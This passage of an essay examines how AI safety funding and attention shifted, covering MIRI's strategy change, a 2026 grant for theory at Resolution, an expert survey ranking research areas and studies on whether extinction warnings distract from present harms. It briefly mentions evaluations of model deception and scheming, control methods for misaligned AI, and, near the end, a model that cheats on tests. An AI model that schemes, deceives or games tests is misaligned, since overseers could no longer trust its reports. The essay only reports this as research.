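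When MIRI changed its strategy, public communication displaced research. This is different from research on an easily explained threat displacing research on a harder one, and nobody on the agent foundations team left to study how chatbots affect teenagers. In its December 2024 update, MIRI described the case for its new strategy as "a lot simpler and less technical" than the case for its old one. A simpler case is easier to explain to donors, but MIRI wasn't sure that those who had funded its mathematical research would also fund public communication.

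### How agent foundations faded and came back

Researchers in agent foundations try to describe mathematically how an ideal decision-maker would reason. Textbook theories usually place the decision-maker outside the world it is thinking about, like a person playing a video game. A real AI system is part of the world, has limited computing power, and may have to predict what it will do after someone has modified it. Agent foundations is hard to explain to a layperson, and it is even harder to explain how the work would be useful.

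The field's interest in agent foundations seems to have faded around 2020 and 2021, when the dataset's entries on the subject become fewer. Public concern about AI was still fairly low, so easily explained threats are unlikely to have caused the decline. Language models are a better explanation. Once it looked as if powerful AI would come from large neural networks, researchers could run experiments on systems that resembled the dangerous ones, and a theory that applied to any possible agent seemed less urgent. MIRI had already moved its main effort from agent foundations to more engineering-heavy research in 2017.

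In July 2026, Coefficient Giving made its largest ever AI safety grant to Resolution, an organisation that specialises in theory. Resolution had existed only since June, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). Its leader is Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at AISI. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is guaranteed and the other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs. The guaranteed part is about 19 times what MIRI expected to spend in 2024.

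Resolution plans to combine theory with careful experiments and use AI for part of the research. It argues that the best AI systems can now make real progress on theoretical problems, and that theory suits them because researchers have more ways to check whether a theoretical result is right than whether a better test score means anything. By 2026, language models had become the main argument for funding theory, after helping to push it out of fashion around 2020.

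Several of the people who lost their jobs at MIRI have joined a new Agent Foundations team at Resolution. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen lists Demski, Scott Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat among its members and says it will continue research in the spirit of MIRI's team. The work took about two years to find another institution. Gillen still considers efforts to delay or stop the race to superintelligence a higher priority than most technical safety work, including his own, so even some theorists who went back to theory share MIRI's ranking.

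The grant is strong evidence that easily explained threats have not deprived harder problems of money. Concern about AI was widespread by mid-2026, and the field's biggest donor still put $160 million into work that most people would struggle to describe. Because so much of the money comes from a few large donors, very few people have to agree to such a grant. Resolution says the grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation.

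There is also no sign that public attention produced the money. Coefficient gives other reasons for spending faster, mainly that AI is improving quickly and that it is worth building up organisations that can use money from new donors, who may soon arrive. Trippenbach and colleagues note that elites and institutions mostly decide what happens to an issue when the public cares little about it, and they see this as a reason to make people care about AI. But public indifference can help a topic like agent foundations, because nobody outside the field objects to a large grant.

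One grant can't show how the balance of the whole field changed. Coefficient Giving expected to commit over $1 billion to technical safety, security and field-building in 2026, including $352 million in August, slightly more than in all of 2025. Resolution's grant is less than a sixth of the expected 2026 total. Other large grants included more than $70 million to Redwood Research, whose work includes methods for using AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, and $68 million to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress for the public. Coefficient hasn't published how its funding divides between accessible threats and harder problems, and many projects would be difficult to classify, so nobody can give s and s′ real values.

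A shortage of people now limits the field more than a shortage of money. Coefficient says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. Resolution pays well above what universities and non-profits do, so it may hire theorists who were already working on hard problems elsewhere. In that case, a large grant for theory would partly relocate existing work instead of adding to it. Recruiting people who are new to the field avoids this problem. Coefficient approved an initial $10 million for an institute where the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. The approval came 12 days after the first conversation about the institute.

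OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* gives another reason hard problems can attract money. OpenAI contributed to the Alignment Project partly to support conceptual work that people can do outside the leading companies. A mathematician, for example, can work on a proof without access to a company's newest model.

### What specialists would choose

A fall in harder problems' share of research is bad only if they deserve a larger share. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked specialists which kinds of technical research were most promising. They invited 515 people, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. The survey covered 105 research areas, and each person rated only the areas they knew.

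The specialists scored each area from 1 to 5 on importance and tractability. Importance measured how strongly they agreed that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. Tractability measured how strongly they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score out of 25.

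| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicting which abilities will emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| Evaluations for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| Evaluations of deception, scheming, persuasion and a model's awareness of its situation | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| Evaluations of hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 |
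| How language models reason, and the limits of that reasoning | 5.00 | 3.50 | 17.50 |
| Getting a model to reveal what it knows | 4.25 | 3.25 | 13.81 |

Three of the top five areas were evaluations of dangers that people can understand without training. Governments that fund these evaluations are doing roughly what these specialists recommended, so the growth of evaluations is weak evidence that the public has pulled the field away from experts' priorities.

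The survey can't show how far experts share the public's other concerns, because O'Brien and colleagues left out policy and social research, such as studies of job losses. The Delphi panel that Saeri and colleagues consulted did consider unemployment and inequality, and took both seriously.

Pure theory did badly in the survey. One of the lowest-ranked areas was research on which of many possible solutions a training procedure tends to settle on, which is close to what Silverstein and Ganguli are studying with Alignment Project funding. Either the British government's reviewers saw something these specialists missed, or a fund for hard problems supported a project in an area that many specialists would rank near the bottom. But reviewers judge individual proposals, and an unpromising area can still contain a very good one.

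The survey's question about $10 million over two years also put theory at a disadvantage, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. Getting a model to reveal what it knows, one of the field's older theoretical problems, scored as high on importance as measuring the cyber threat from advanced models. It ranked lower overall because specialists doubted that a small, short grant would achieve much. Resolution has 16 times as much money if it meets the conditions, and it has AI tools that didn't exist when the survey closed. Specialists might rate theory as more tractable today.

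The exact order means little. Only three people rated the importance of evaluations for biological and similar weapons, and their average of 4.67 means that two gave a 5 and one a 4. If one of the 5s had been a 3, the area would have dropped from second to about fourteenth. The specialists may also have favoured their own subjects, and O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check because the survey was anonymous. But evaluations scored well in several areas, including one that 14 people rated, so the general preference for practical testing is more reliable than any single score.

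O'Brien and colleagues argue that, without a ranking to guide them, funders and new researchers may follow the most visible laboratories and the most popular methods, crowding out less publicised work that would do more good. This kind of attention comes from inside the field rather than from public fear, but a student who chooses interpretability because a famous company's researchers work on it may still neglect a harder or duller problem.

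### Whether talk of extinction hides present harms

Many critics argue the reverse, that warnings about extinction draw attention from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions about who gets a job or a loan. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a humanities scholar observed that books about superintelligence contain such vivid stories that the subject is "a very easy thing to talk about", which doesn't make it the greatest risk. On this view, extinction is easier to explain than the statistics of a biased hiring system.

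Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about catastrophic threats from AI distracts people from its present harms. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total, 1,500 from the United Kingdom and the rest from the United States. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, each with a short introduction. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results.

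The headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one. The increase was about a quarter of a point in the two experiments that used a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, people who had read about catastrophe also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms. Participants in the third and largest experiment thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had read.

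One contrary result came from the second experiment, in which people who had read the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the large number of comparisons, and the third experiment found no such effect. Participants answered just after reading a few headlines, so the experiments don't measure the effect of years of news about extinction.

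A larger limitation is that a person can worry about two problems at once, but a minister can't spend the same £10 million on both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, treats Hoes and Gilardi's results as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether talk of extinction affects funding, expertise and what regulators work on. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

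*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harms into two steps. The talk has to shift public or political attention towards the future, and that shift has to reduce efforts to deal with harm today. The paper finds little support for the charge, because attention to present harms has not fallen and in some cases has grown alongside talk of extinction.

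That is a good answer to the claim that present harms lost attention in absolute terms. Critics could still reply that present harms get a smaller share of attention than before, or that they would have received even more if nobody had talked about extinction. The second claim is as hard to test as the missing 78 in the earlier example. Supporters of work on extinction risk face the same difficulty when they complain that chatbots and children get too much attention.

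Research on bias has lost ground at AISI and at the five companies that Strauss and colleagues studied. But ministers cited security and crime as reasons for changing AISI's remit, and the companies had commercial reasons to concentrate on testing their products before release. Neither case shows that warnings about extinction caused this.

Campaigners who worry about extinction may even increase attention to present harms. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend messages about jobs and children partly because people avoid reminders of death and find it hard to imagine a danger with no precedent in their own lives. If campaigners take that advice, some of the money donated to prevent extinction will pay for messages about everyday harms.

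The two sides have partly separate research communities, usually called AI ethics and AI safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) describe them in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* as competing for public attention and funding, sometimes trying to discredit each other and sometimes sharing conferences without discussing their differences. The study compared 1,770 ethics papers from two conferences with 1,780 safety papers, mostly from an earlier collection and the websites of 35 organisations. The totals are similar because of how the researchers chose the papers, so they don't show which field is larger or better funded.

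Ethics papers dealt more with injustice and harm that had already happened, and safety papers more with risks from capabilities AI systems might develop. But researchers in both fields were concerned about a lack of transparency, results that other researchers can't reproduce, and weak governance. Work on these shared problems doesn't have to take effort away from either field. If outside researchers could examine a company's records of how it trained a model, one team could look for the source of the model's bias against some job applicants while another used the same records to find out why the model cheats on tests.
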